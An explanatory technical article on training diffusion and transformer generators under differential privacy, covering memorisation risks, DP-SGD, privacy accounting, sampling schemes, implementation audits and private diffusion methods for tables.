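# Training diffusion and transformer generators under differential privacy for tables and text

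## What does it mean to train a generator under differential privacy?

A generator is a machine-learning model that produces new records resembling its training data, such as hospital admission rows for patients who do not exist or customer emails that nobody sent. Banks and health agencies are interested in this synthetic data because it might let them share the patterns in their records without sharing the records themselves. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can change the result of a computation. When a generator is trained under DP, the computation is the whole training run and the result is the finished model. The usual method adds random noise during training, but enough noise makes the model useless.

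### Two kinds of generator

Most language models are autoregressive transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer is a neural network in which each position in a sequence can draw information from other positions. In the decoder-only version, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes as the consistent choice across most major models, a position can draw only on itself and what came before it. The network turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token; to write, it samples one, appends it and repeats. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, show to be the same as maximising the probability of the training text:

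$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

Here the x's are tokens and θ is the model's parameters. A position adds 1.39 to the loss if the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9.

Diffusion models work on vectors of numbers, such as an image or a suitably encoded table row. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe them as a pair of processes, one that gradually turns data into noise and a learned one that runs the other way. The first needs no learning. At noise level k, a record x⁰ becomes

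$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise (no relation to the privacy parameter below) and ᾱ shrinks towards zero as k rises. At ᾱ = 0.64, a value of 2 with a noise draw of −1 becomes 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1. The network receives the noisy record and the level k, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, ‖ε − ε̂(xᵏ, k)‖², averaged over records, noise draws and levels. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simplified loss, and current work such as *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026) still uses it. As *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) explains, the original procedure picks a level at random for each example in each batch. To generate a record, the model starts from pure noise and removes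 a little at a time.

### Why synthetic data can leak

Both losses fall when the model fits its training records more closely, whether it has learned a general pattern or one patient's details. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses "memorisation" to mean that a model's weights encode specific training sequences, so that the model gives them very high probability. A language model writes by sampling from its probabilities, so it can reproduce a memorised sequence. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the amount of extractable text rose with model size and with repetition in the training data.

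For tables, good measurements come from a competition run by the Vector Institute in Canada. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers trained ordinary diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. They then gave contestants a list of transactions and asked them to identify the half that came from the training set (the members), a task known as membership inference. The score was the share of members found while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the non-members, so guessing scores 10%. The winning team found 46% of the members when it had the model and 25% when it had only the synthetic table.

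Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, ran a similar test on text. They planted test records, or canaries, among film reviews and news articles, fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on the result and had it write synthetic versions. The canaries were ordinary reviews and articles, each repeated 12 times. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text, and used only which words followed which, could rank a random planted record above a random absent one 74% of the time for reviews and 68% for news, where guessing gives 50%. An attacker with the model's own probabilities managed 91% and 99%. Almost none of this was copying. In a further test with 50-word canaries, eight-word runs from a canary hardly ever appeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the canary had been in the training data, so a filter that deletes near-copies would not have stopped the leak.

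There are reasons not to overstate the danger. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can reproduce text it has never seen. Llama 2 13B can generate Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about missing every shot you don't take, but it can also generate a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. Reproduction is therefore evidence of memorization only when compared with results on similar text from outside the training set. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) calls verbatim regurgitation of pretraining data overrated as a threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, because pretraining corpora are vast and training makes few passes over them. Those reasons apply poorly to a hospital's table or a company's fine-tuning set, and the two membership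 tests above did include a comparison with data from outside the training set. So data is not guaranteed to be private just because it is synthetic.

### The definition

DP builds the same comparison into a requirement. Take a dataset D and a neighbouring dataset D′, which differs from D only by the presence or absence of one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair, either way round, and for every set S of possible outputs,

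$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When a generator is trained under differential privacy, the mechanism M in the definition is the training run, and its output is the trained weights. Epsilon limits the factor by which the probability of any set of outputs can change when one training record changes, and delta is a small additive allowance on top of that limit. Smaller values of either mean more privacy.

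A survey with coin flips illustrates the formula. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* describes one about illegal drug use, in which each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user then answers yes with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%, a ratio of 3, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single yes doesn't prove that the respondent uses drugs, but with 1,000 answers the surveyor can subtract the expected effect of the 500 or so random ones and estimate the true rate.

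Epsilon also has a meaning in terms of belief. Suppose an attacker knows every record in the dataset except one, knows what that one would contain, and wonders only whether it is there. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, prove that with delta at zero, DP is equivalent to a pair of limits on what this attacker can come to believe. Starting from probability p, the upper limit is

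$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

which gives these ceilings:

| Epsilon | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

At epsilon 10, the formula places almost no limit on what this attacker could learn. Yet *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide mostly by Google researchers, calls values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. The argument for the larger values is that real attackers know far less than this imaginary one, and the guide recommends testing a system with actual attacks as well as reporting its epsilon. That is fair, but the case for privacy at epsilon 10 then depends more on those tests and on assumptions about attackers than on the theorem.

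Delta must also be small, because a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability delta satisfies the definition even at epsilon zero. With a delta of one over the number of records, it would expose one person on average, so practitioners set delta below that. Kazan and colleagues show that under (ε, δ)-DP, the epsilon limit can fail with probability greater than delta. That probability is still low when delta is small. By their formula, at epsilon 1 and a delta of one in a million, the 73% ceiling holds with at least 99% probability.

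Differential privacy limits only what a person's participation adds to what others can learn about them, so it doesn't hide facts about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, everyone who knows that Alice smokes will revise their view of her health, whether or not she took part.

A "record" can be one table row, one text sequence, one document or everything from one user. The literature calls this choice the privacy unit, and an epsilon is hard to interpret without it. For example, if a person contributes five rows and the guarantee covers single rows at epsilon 2, the guarantee for that person as a whole is only epsilon 10 (when delta is zero), which raises the ceiling in the table from 88% to 99.995%.

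### Adding up the cost, and stopping the meter

Training uses the private data thousands of times, so the total privacy loss has to be calculated across all the steps. Under basic composition, the epsilons and deltas of successive computations on the same data simply add. For two independent computations with delta at zero, this is because their probabilities multiply, and so do the e^ε factors, giving e^(2ε). The sum usually overstates the privacy loss. For 1,000 steps at epsilon 0.01 each, it comes to 10, while the advanced composition theorem, which Ponomareva and colleagues also give, yields about 1.8 with an extra delta of one in a million. Privacy accountants, the procedures that calculate the total for real training runs, give even tighter bounds.

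Post-processing a differentially private output causes no further privacy loss, provided the processing does not use the private data again. Sampling uses only the trained weights, so a privately trained generator can produce unlimited synthetic data under the same privacy guarantee. Someone who collects a billion synthetic rows, or any model trained on them, can learn no more about the training set than the weights already reveal.

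### One step of DP-SGD

An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the average loss over a batch of examples. The gradient is a vector that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The step then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing limits how much one unusual record can affect the update. DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, computes a separate gradient for each example, clips it to a maximum length, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

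Take a model with two parameters and a batch of three records.

- The first record has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. With a clipping limit of 1, DP-SGD divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1.
- The second, (0.3, −0.4), has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
- The third, (0, −2), becomes (0, −1).

The sum is (0.9, −0.6). Adding or removing any one record can now change the sum by a vector of length at most 1, so a fixed amount of noise can mask the change. DP-SGD adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. The noise's standard deviation is the clipping limit times a number called the noise multiplier. If the multiplier is 1 and the draws are −0.5 and 1.1, the noisy sum is (0.4, 0.5), and dividing by the batch size gives about (0.13, 0.17). At a learning rate of 0.1, the two parameters change by −0.013 and −0.017. Without the noise, the second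 parameter would have increased.

A bigger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the sum. With 3,000 records in the same proportions, the sum would be (900, −600), while the noise would stay the same size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, therefore track the noise-batch ratio, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, as a better guide to how well a model will learn than the multiplier alone. In this example, the ratio falls from 1/3 to 1/3,000. Real models need such large batches because training adds noise for every parameter. With a million parameters and a multiplier of 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000, while each record's contribution has a length of at most 1.

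The final update can be more elaborate than plain gradient descent. McKenna and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which preserves the privacy guarantee by post-processing because it uses only the noisy gradients. DP-SGD is computationally demanding mainly because it needs a separate gradient for every example, which ordinary training software does not readily provide, as well as large batches and extra tuning.

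### Tables and text as private data

In a table, one row often stands for one person, and the row is the usual privacy unit. *Tabular Data Synthesis with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) lists several features that make tables difficult to model, including columns that mix categories with numbers, distributions with several peaks, heavily skewed classes and non-linear dependencies between columns. Tables can also be small. If 20 of 20,000 rows carry a rare diagnosis and each row's gradient is clipped to a length of at most 1, those rows can add at most 20 to the length of a batch's gradient sum, even if all 20 land in the same batch.

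Text collections can be much larger, which makes the noise matter less. McKenna and colleagues train on a corpus of about 3.3 billion words and consider datasets of 100 million people, each contributing one sequence. Real text seldom fits that one-sequence-per-person assumption. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a bank's chat assistant, where one customer's account number may recur across many conversations, so protecting each conversation separately can fail to protect the number. Grouping the data by user handles that case, but if five members of a family each write about the same relative's illness, the user-level guarantee covers the illness only at roughly five times the epsilon.

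## How is the privacy cost of a training run calculated?

DP-SGD produces a long series of noisy gradient sums, and the standard analysis assumes that an attacker sees all of them, although developers usually release only the final weights. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that hiding the intermediate sums doesn't improve the guarantee in general without further assumptions about the loss function. The privacy cost of a run is therefore calculated for the whole series of sums, and it depends on the amount of noise, the number of steps and how the software picks each batch.

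### Repeated Gaussian noise

In the simplest case, every step uses the whole dataset. With a clipping limit of 1, one record changes the gradient sum by at most 1, and the noise's standard deviation equals the noise multiplier, s. The attacker therefore has to distinguish between two bell curves with standard deviation s whose centres are at most 1 apart.

The Rényi divergence of order α measures how much two distributions P and Q differ:

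$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{\ln \int P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx}{\alpha-1}$$

A higher α gives more weight to rare outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. For the two bell curves, the divergence is at most α/(2s²). Bun and Steinke introduced zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). It requires the divergence between the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets to be at most ρα for every α above 1. One noisy sum therefore satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/(2s²).

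The costs of successive steps add up. Each step draws fresh noise, so the probabilities of the steps multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. T steps cost

$$\rho = \frac{T}{2s^2}$$

and *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) gives the conversion back to the usual guarantee:

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

When ρ is small, the square-root term dominates, so epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, rather than linearly as it would under basic composition.

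Suppose training takes 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 20, and delta is 10⁻⁵. Then ρ = 100/800 = 0.125, and epsilon is at most 0.125 + 2√(0.125 × 11.5), or about 2.5.

The true value is lower. A hundred Gaussian steps with a multiplier of 20 reveal exactly as much as one step with a multiplier of s′ = 20/√100 = 2, and for a single step there is an exact formula, which Chua, Kumar and colleagues use for batches in a fixed order:

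$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(-s'\varepsilon + \frac{1}{2s'}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-s'\varepsilon - \frac{1}{2s'}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives an epsilon of about 2.0. A sharper conversion from ρ gives about 2.2. Chen, Gong and Wang (2026) use this conversion for private tables in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*. They acknowledge that zCDP can be looser than newer methods, but keep it for consistency with earlier work on tables.

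Developers can use this slack to add less noise. For a target epsilon of 2.5, the exact formula allows a multiplier of about 16 instead of 20. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen and Pandey, 2026) proves how much protection ρ alone guarantees. At ρ = 0.125, this equals the protection of a single Gaussian step with a multiplier of about 1.6, although the noise in this run provides as much protection as a single step with a multiplier of 2.

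### Why dataset size decides utility

These formulas don't include the number of records, so the run above has the same epsilon with 50,000 records as with 5,000, though the models will differ in quality.

With one million parameters and a multiplier of 20, the noise vector has a length of about 20 × √1,000,000 = 20,000. Dividing by the number of records gives the noise in the average gradient:

| Records | Noise-batch ratio | Length of noise in the average gradient | Maximum length of the average clipped gradient |
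|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 4 | 1 |

The noise-batch ratio, here the multiplier divided by the number of records, is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of parameters gives the length of the noise. With 5,000 records, the developer would have to cut the multiplier to 2 to bring the length back down to 0.4. By the same conversion as before, this would raise epsilon from 2.5 to about 36, which is too high for a useful privacy guarantee.

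A noise length of 4 doesn't necessarily prevent the model from learning. The noise spreads over a million directions, so its standard deviation along the true gradient is only 0.004. Noise from different steps also partly cancels, while the gradients tend to keep pointing the same way. Still, a tenfold increase in the ratio makes learning much harder. McKenna and colleagues can rely on this ratio because the privacy noise is usually larger than the random variation between batches.

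### What random sampling saves

A training step leaks less about each record when it uses a random sample instead of the full dataset. Under Poisson subsampling, each record enters each batch independently with probability q. A step reveals nothing about a record that isn't in its batch, and the attacker doesn't know which records are. If including a record in the batch changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, sampling lowers that bound to 1 − q + qe^ε. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the bound is about 1.017, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.017.

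If each batch in the 50,000-record example instead contains a random tenth of the records, and the developer cuts the multiplier to 2, the noise-batch ratio is still 2/5,000 = 0.0004. A hundred steps now amount to 10 passes over the data instead of 100. If the batches came in a fixed order that the attacker knew, each record would take part in 10 steps, and the exact formula would give an epsilon of about 7.5. With Poisson subsampling, a standard calculation with Rényi divergences gives about 2.6. The same kind of calculation gives 2.2 for full-batch training, so subsampling provides nearly the same guarantee with a tenth of the computation.

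With sampling, a single ρ loses most of the reduction in privacy loss that sampling provides, because it has to bound the divergence at every α. The attacker compares a bell curve with a mixture in which the record shifts the sum with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. The divergence of this mixture stays low at small α but climbs steeply at large α, where the rare event that the record was in the batch dominates.

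Rényi accountants avoid this by keeping a separate running total for each of many values of α. At the end they convert each total to an epsilon and report the smallest.

Accountants based on privacy loss distributions (PLDs) give even tighter bounds. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. This loss is random because the outcome is random, and the total loss of a run is the sum of the losses of its steps. The accountant computes the distribution of that sum numerically and uses it to find the epsilon for a given delta. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) describes such methods as accurate to within a small error.

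The choice of accountant can greatly change the bound on epsilon. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considers a run of 10,000 steps that makes one pass over the data on average, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million. For this same run, a Rényi accountant gives an epsilon below 3.43, and a PLD accountant gives one below 1.96.

### Shuffled batches with Poisson accounting

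Most training software doesn't use Poisson subsampling. It shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, because random access is slow for datasets that don't fit in memory, and because compilers and some chips need fixed batch sizes. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. It then became common to shuffle the data but report the epsilon calculated for Poisson subsampling.

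Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed that shuffling records into fixed-size batches can give less privacy than Poisson subsampling. In a model with one parameter, for example, every record might have a gradient of −1 except the target, whose gradient is +1. If every batch has exactly 100 records, the gradients sum to −98 in the batch with the target and −100 in every other batch. The other records therefore help to reveal which batch contains the target, and once an attacker knows that, the random order no longer protects it. Poisson subsampling includes each record independently, so the other records don't help to locate the target.

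For the run with 10,000 steps and a multiplier of 0.5, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson subsampling, but the true epsilon with shuffling is above 10.99. It would be about 11.00 without any shuffling, so shuffling barely reduces it. At a multiplier of 1.3, epsilon is still higher with shuffling (above 0.26) than with Poisson subsampling (below 0.031). In the experiments of Chua, Kumar and colleagues, however, shuffling needed less noise than Poisson subsampling when epsilon was large.

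These are worst-case results. An audit can partly show whether real training leaks this much, because it gives a lower limit on the leak to compare with the accountant's upper limit. Under (ε, δ)-DP, an attack's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. If an attack finds 50% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, then ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, assuming δ is negligible.

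*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) trained models many times, with and without a target record, and had an attacker guess whether each model had been trained on it. For a small image classifier with a claimed epsilon of 1.0, the measured epsilon was 3.46 at a batch size of 100 and 0.96 at a batch size of 1,000. Across all the experiments, the measured value reached about four times the claimed one. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and fairly strong attackers, who could insert crafted gradients into the training run. The practical danger is therefore smaller than the theorem suggests, but the reported epsilon is still wrong, because DP is supposed to hold against every attacker.

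Annamalai and colleagues also tested two sloppy versions of shuffling, which they found in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training. One shuffles the data only partially, and the other forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. With a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the measured epsilon was 0.29 for partial shuffling and 1.00 for shuffling whole batches.

### Making the code match the theory

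One repair is to implement Poisson subsampling properly. Chua, Kumar and colleagues propose a truncated version with a maximum batch size. If a batch comes out too large, the software drops records at random, and if it's too small, it adds dummy records with zero weight. The hardware then always sees the same batch size. Truncation changes the mechanism slightly, and the analysis pays for this by adding

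$$T\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\Pr[\text{batch exceeds the maximum}]$$

to delta. The addition can be tiny. In the example with batches of about 5,000 out of 50,000 records, a maximum of 5,500 adds less than 10⁻⁸ to a delta of 10⁻⁵.

The same researchers tested the effect on utility by training models to predict clicks on a dataset of about 46 million online ads, at epsilon 5. At equal noise, truncated Poisson subsampling and shuffling performed about equally well. When shuffling used enough noise to meet its own privacy guarantee, it did worse at small epsilons, even with an optimistic estimate of its privacy loss. With Poisson subsampling, about 37% of the examples never appear in any batch during a run equivalent to one epoch (a full pass over the data). This hurt ordinary training but made no visible difference to private training. *VaultGemma* (2025) also used truncated Poisson subsampling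 to train Google's 1-billion-parameter language model, with padding below 2% of the batch.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) propose another option in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*. In each epoch, the software independently assigns every record to one randomly chosen batch, so no record goes unused. They report that this is about as easy to implement as shuffling, with privacy similar to or better than that of Poisson subsampling in practical settings. However, *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) finds that, for DP-SGD, the two methods are similar at small epsilons but Poisson subsampling is substantially better at larger ones.

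No sampling scheme makes the noise unnecessary. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that in one shuffled epoch of M steps, either the noise multiplier is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or a worst-case attacker has a substantial advantage. With 10,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.23. Below it, some attacker can tell whether the target record was present with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 27% each. The threshold falls slowly, to 0.19 at a million steps, and the result extends to Poisson subsampling up to a constant factor. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that strong privacy and high utility are incompatible under the standard worst-case assumptions. That seems too general to me if it rests on the formula alone, since utility depends on the ratio of noise to batch size.

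 A multiplier of 0.23 does real damage in a batch of five records and very little in a batch of 100,000.

### What counts as a neighbouring dataset

So far, neighbouring datasets have differed by the presence or absence of one record. The Poisson analysis normally uses this definition, called add/remove adjacency. It doesn't suit shuffling, because the number of records must equal the batch size times the number of batches. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues therefore use zeroing-out adjacency, which replaces the record with a dummy whose gradient is always zero. The dataset stays the same size, and the gradient sum still changes by at most 1. Ponomareva and colleagues treat epsilons under these two definitions as comparable in meaning.

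Replace-one adjacency swaps a record for any other record. The sum can then change by 2, for instance when a gradient of +1 becomes −1. In the full-batch example, this quadruples ρ to 0.5 and raises epsilon from 2.5 under add/remove adjacency to 5.3, even though the training run is the same.

### Correlated noise

Random sampling is impractical in some systems, for example when data arrives as a stream. Correlated-noise training does not require it. DP-FTRL, which Kairouz and colleagues published in 2021, is an early version of this method, and matrix factorisation is its general form.

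A model's weights depend on the running total of its gradients, so noise matters less if later steps cancel part of it. Suppose each step adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the previous step's fresh noise. After 100 steps, the noise in the running total has a standard deviation about 5.1 times that of one fresh draw, compared with 10 times for independent noise. The cancellation also helps the attacker somewhat, because the noise in one step carries information about the noise in the next. If each record appears only once, offsetting this takes about 15% more noise, which raises the 5.1 to 5.9. The running total is still about 41% less noisy than with DP-SGD at the same privacy level, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the order of the records.

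In matrix terms, let G hold the gradients, one step per row, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running totals. The method writes A as a product BC and releases

$$B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ$$

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. The matrix C determines how much one record can affect the release, and so how large Z must be. B determines how much of the noise ends up in the totals. When records appear in several epochs, the cost also depends on how often they appear and how far apart.

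Developers can combine correlated noise with random sampling, but their benefits partly overlap. In *DP-λCGD* (2026), the best correlation strength under Balls-and-Bins sampling was lower than the error in the running totals alone would suggest. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* finds that, with correlated noise, Balls-and-Bins is better than Poisson subsampling up to an epsilon of about 16, the reverse of its result for DP-SGD at larger epsilons. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced JAX-Privacy 1.0, a Google library that supports correlated noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing.

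### Costs that the accountant never sees

A privacy accountant includes only the steps entered into it, and hyperparameter tuning is an obvious omission. If a developer tries 20 learning rates on the private data, each with the full-batch run above, and releases all the results, ρ rises from 0.125 to 2.5 and epsilon from 2.5 to about 13. If only the best model is released, selection methods designed for this can reduce the privacy loss. Tuning on public data avoids the extra loss. The epsilon of a single run is not a valid guarantee for a model chosen as the best of 20.

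With tables, private data can leak before training starts. Many generators need the minimum and maximum of each numerical column, and many implementations read them directly from the private data. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) tested this leak in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, using 4,898 records of wine measurements. They attacked an outlier with values of 289 and 440 in two columns where the other records reached only 146.5 and 366.5. They trained 200 models with this record and 200 without it, using two statistical generators at epsilon 1. The attacker used only simple statistics of the synthetic columns, such as the minimum, maximum and mean.

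When the software read the ranges from the data, the attack was almost perfect, regardless of the generator. When the ranges came from outside the data or from a differentially private estimate, the attack did no better than guessing, with one exception. With a private range estimate, it failed even when the preprocessing and the generator each had an epsilon of 100. This doesn't show that epsilon 100 is safe, because the result comes from a single attack that depends heavily on the ranges. But an epsilon of 1 for the generator gives little protection if the preprocessing reveals the outlier. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) reports that estimating the ranges privately reduces utility by 2.5% to 8% on average. Taking them from a published codebook of permitted values avoids this loss.

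A list of categories can leak information in the same way, because a rare diagnosis may be on the list only if a particular patient is in the data. The tokenizer poses a similar risk for text because its vocabulary comes from counts of character strings. The privacy guarantee does not cover a tokenizer built from private text without noise.

### Faulty implementations

A privacy analysis holds only if the code implements the algorithm that was analysed. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs an algorithm on one dataset and records the output of every noisy operation. It then runs the algorithm on a neighbouring dataset but forces the noisy operations to return the recorded outputs. If the runs still differ in code that was not supposed to depend on private data, that data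 has leaked into it. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy operation differ by more than the limit stated in the code. This takes much less compute than training hundreds of models for an attack, and it locates the bug.

Several of the bugs affect synthetic data directly:

- The MOSTLY AI engine ran two noisy operations on the same numerical column, each at the full epsilon, and counted only one of them.
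- Synthcity's version of PrivBayes, a statistical generator, could set the noise to zero under certain settings.
- The dpmm library read the possible values of each column from the private data when the user didn't supply them.
- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, calculated its expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is private under add/remove adjacency.

The bugs that double the true epsilon or switch off the noise undermine the whole guarantee. The Opacus leak is less serious because it concerns only the size of the dataset and shrinks as the dataset grows. The audit found no violations in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy or the OpenDP versions of two table generators, MST and AIM. These may still contain bugs, because the audit can only find errors that its test datasets trigger. It also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the faulty ones may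 contain others.

An earlier audit, *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), had worse results. It examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, a popular neural generator for private tables that is meant to learn from the noisy votes of several models, each trained on a separate part of the data. All six leaked more than their stated epsilon allowed, and their code contained 19 privacy violations in total. Two implementations, including the first one released by the method's inventors, trained a single model on all the data instead of using voting models, and did not track the privacy budget. None of the six matched the utility reported in the original paper, with average shortfalls of 25% to 77%.

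## How is a diffusion model trained privately?

DP-SGD works on a diffusion model as it does on any neural network, but diffusion gradients are unusually variable even before DP-SGD adds noise. For every record, training draws a random noise level k and random noise ε. The gradient depends heavily on both, so the same record and weights can give very different gradients from one draw to the next. Ordinary training compensates by running for a long time. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) report in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* that a standard diffusion model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, took 800,000 steps, while a classifier for the same images took fewer than 80,000. Private training can't run that long, because every step weakens the privacy guarantee. They also point out that the randomness of diffusion compounds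 with the noise that DP-SGD adds.

### Averaging before clipping

Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, proposed a remedy called noise multiplicity. Instead of one noise level and one noise draw per record, each step uses J of them and averages the losses:

$$\tilde\ell_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left\|\epsilon_j - \hat\epsilon\!\left(x_i^{k_j}, k_j\right)\right\|^2$$

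DP-SGD then computes one gradient from this average, clips it and adds noise as usual. Averaging over J draws divides the variance of the loss by J, so 32 draws make its standard deviation nearly six times smaller.

Averaging a record's gradients over several noise levels before clipping can preserve more of the training signal. Suppose a record's gradient is (1, 3) at one noise level and (1, −3) at another, and the clipping limit is 1. If DP-SGD draws one noise level per record, it clips the gradient to (0.32, 0.95) or (0.32, −0.95). Over a large batch the second coordinates cancel, which leaves a signal of 0.32 per record. If it averages the two gradients first, it gets (1, 0), which needs no clipping. The signal is then three times as large, and the privacy noise is the same.

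Using more draws per record doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the record's gradient is clipped to the same limit however many draws go into it. One record can therefore move the sum no further than it could with a single draw, and the privacy accounting stays the same. If the 32 gradients were instead clipped separately and then added, one record could move the sum by up to 32 times the limit.

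The main drawback is extra computation, as each record must pass through the network J times per step. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, increasing the number of draws from 1 to 32 at epsilon 1 cut the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 76.9 to 34.8. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The gains levelled off at about 32 draws, though Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who also cropped and flipped the images at random, still saw improvement at 128.

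### What public pretraining did for images

Dockhorn and colleagues got good results on simple images. At epsilon 1, a classifier trained only on their synthetic digits recognised 95.3% of real ones, compared with 88.2% for the same kind of classifier trained directly on the real digits with DP-SGD. But their networks had fewer than two million parameters and did poorly on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, with an FID of 97.7.

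Ghalebikesabi and colleagues brought that figure down to 9.8 with a model of more than 80 million parameters. They first trained it without privacy on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, then used DP-SGD to fine-tune it on the private images. Classifiers trained on the synthetic CIFAR-10 images reached 88.0% accuracy. The approach also worked on scans of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. A classifier trained on synthetic scans reached 91.1% accuracy, against 96.5% for the best one trained on real scans. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images, not the ImageNet photographs.

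Some of the newest work on images still starts from public models. *DP-SAPF* (2026), for example, selects which parameters to fine-tune. Other work changes the order of learning. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) uses a curriculum, and *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) splits generation into coarse and fine stages.

This recipe is hard to apply to tabular diffusion. Photographs of any subject share edges and textures, but a network built for one table's columns usually can't take another table as input. The tabular models below all learn from the private table alone.

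### TabDDPM and the price of one-hot columns

The usual starting point for tables is *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), which is designed for rows that mix numbers and categories. It transforms each numerical column to have a bell-shaped distribution, then adds the Gaussian noise described earlier. The software fits this transformation to the data, so a private version has to spend part of its privacy budget on the fit or take the transformation from another source.

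Categories need a different kind of noise, because there is nothing halfway between two diagnoses. TabDDPM represents a category as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the true category and 0 everywhere else. The noise replaces the category at random. With c possible categories, the original one survives to noise level k with probability

$$\bar\alpha_k + \frac{1-\bar\alpha_k}{c}$$

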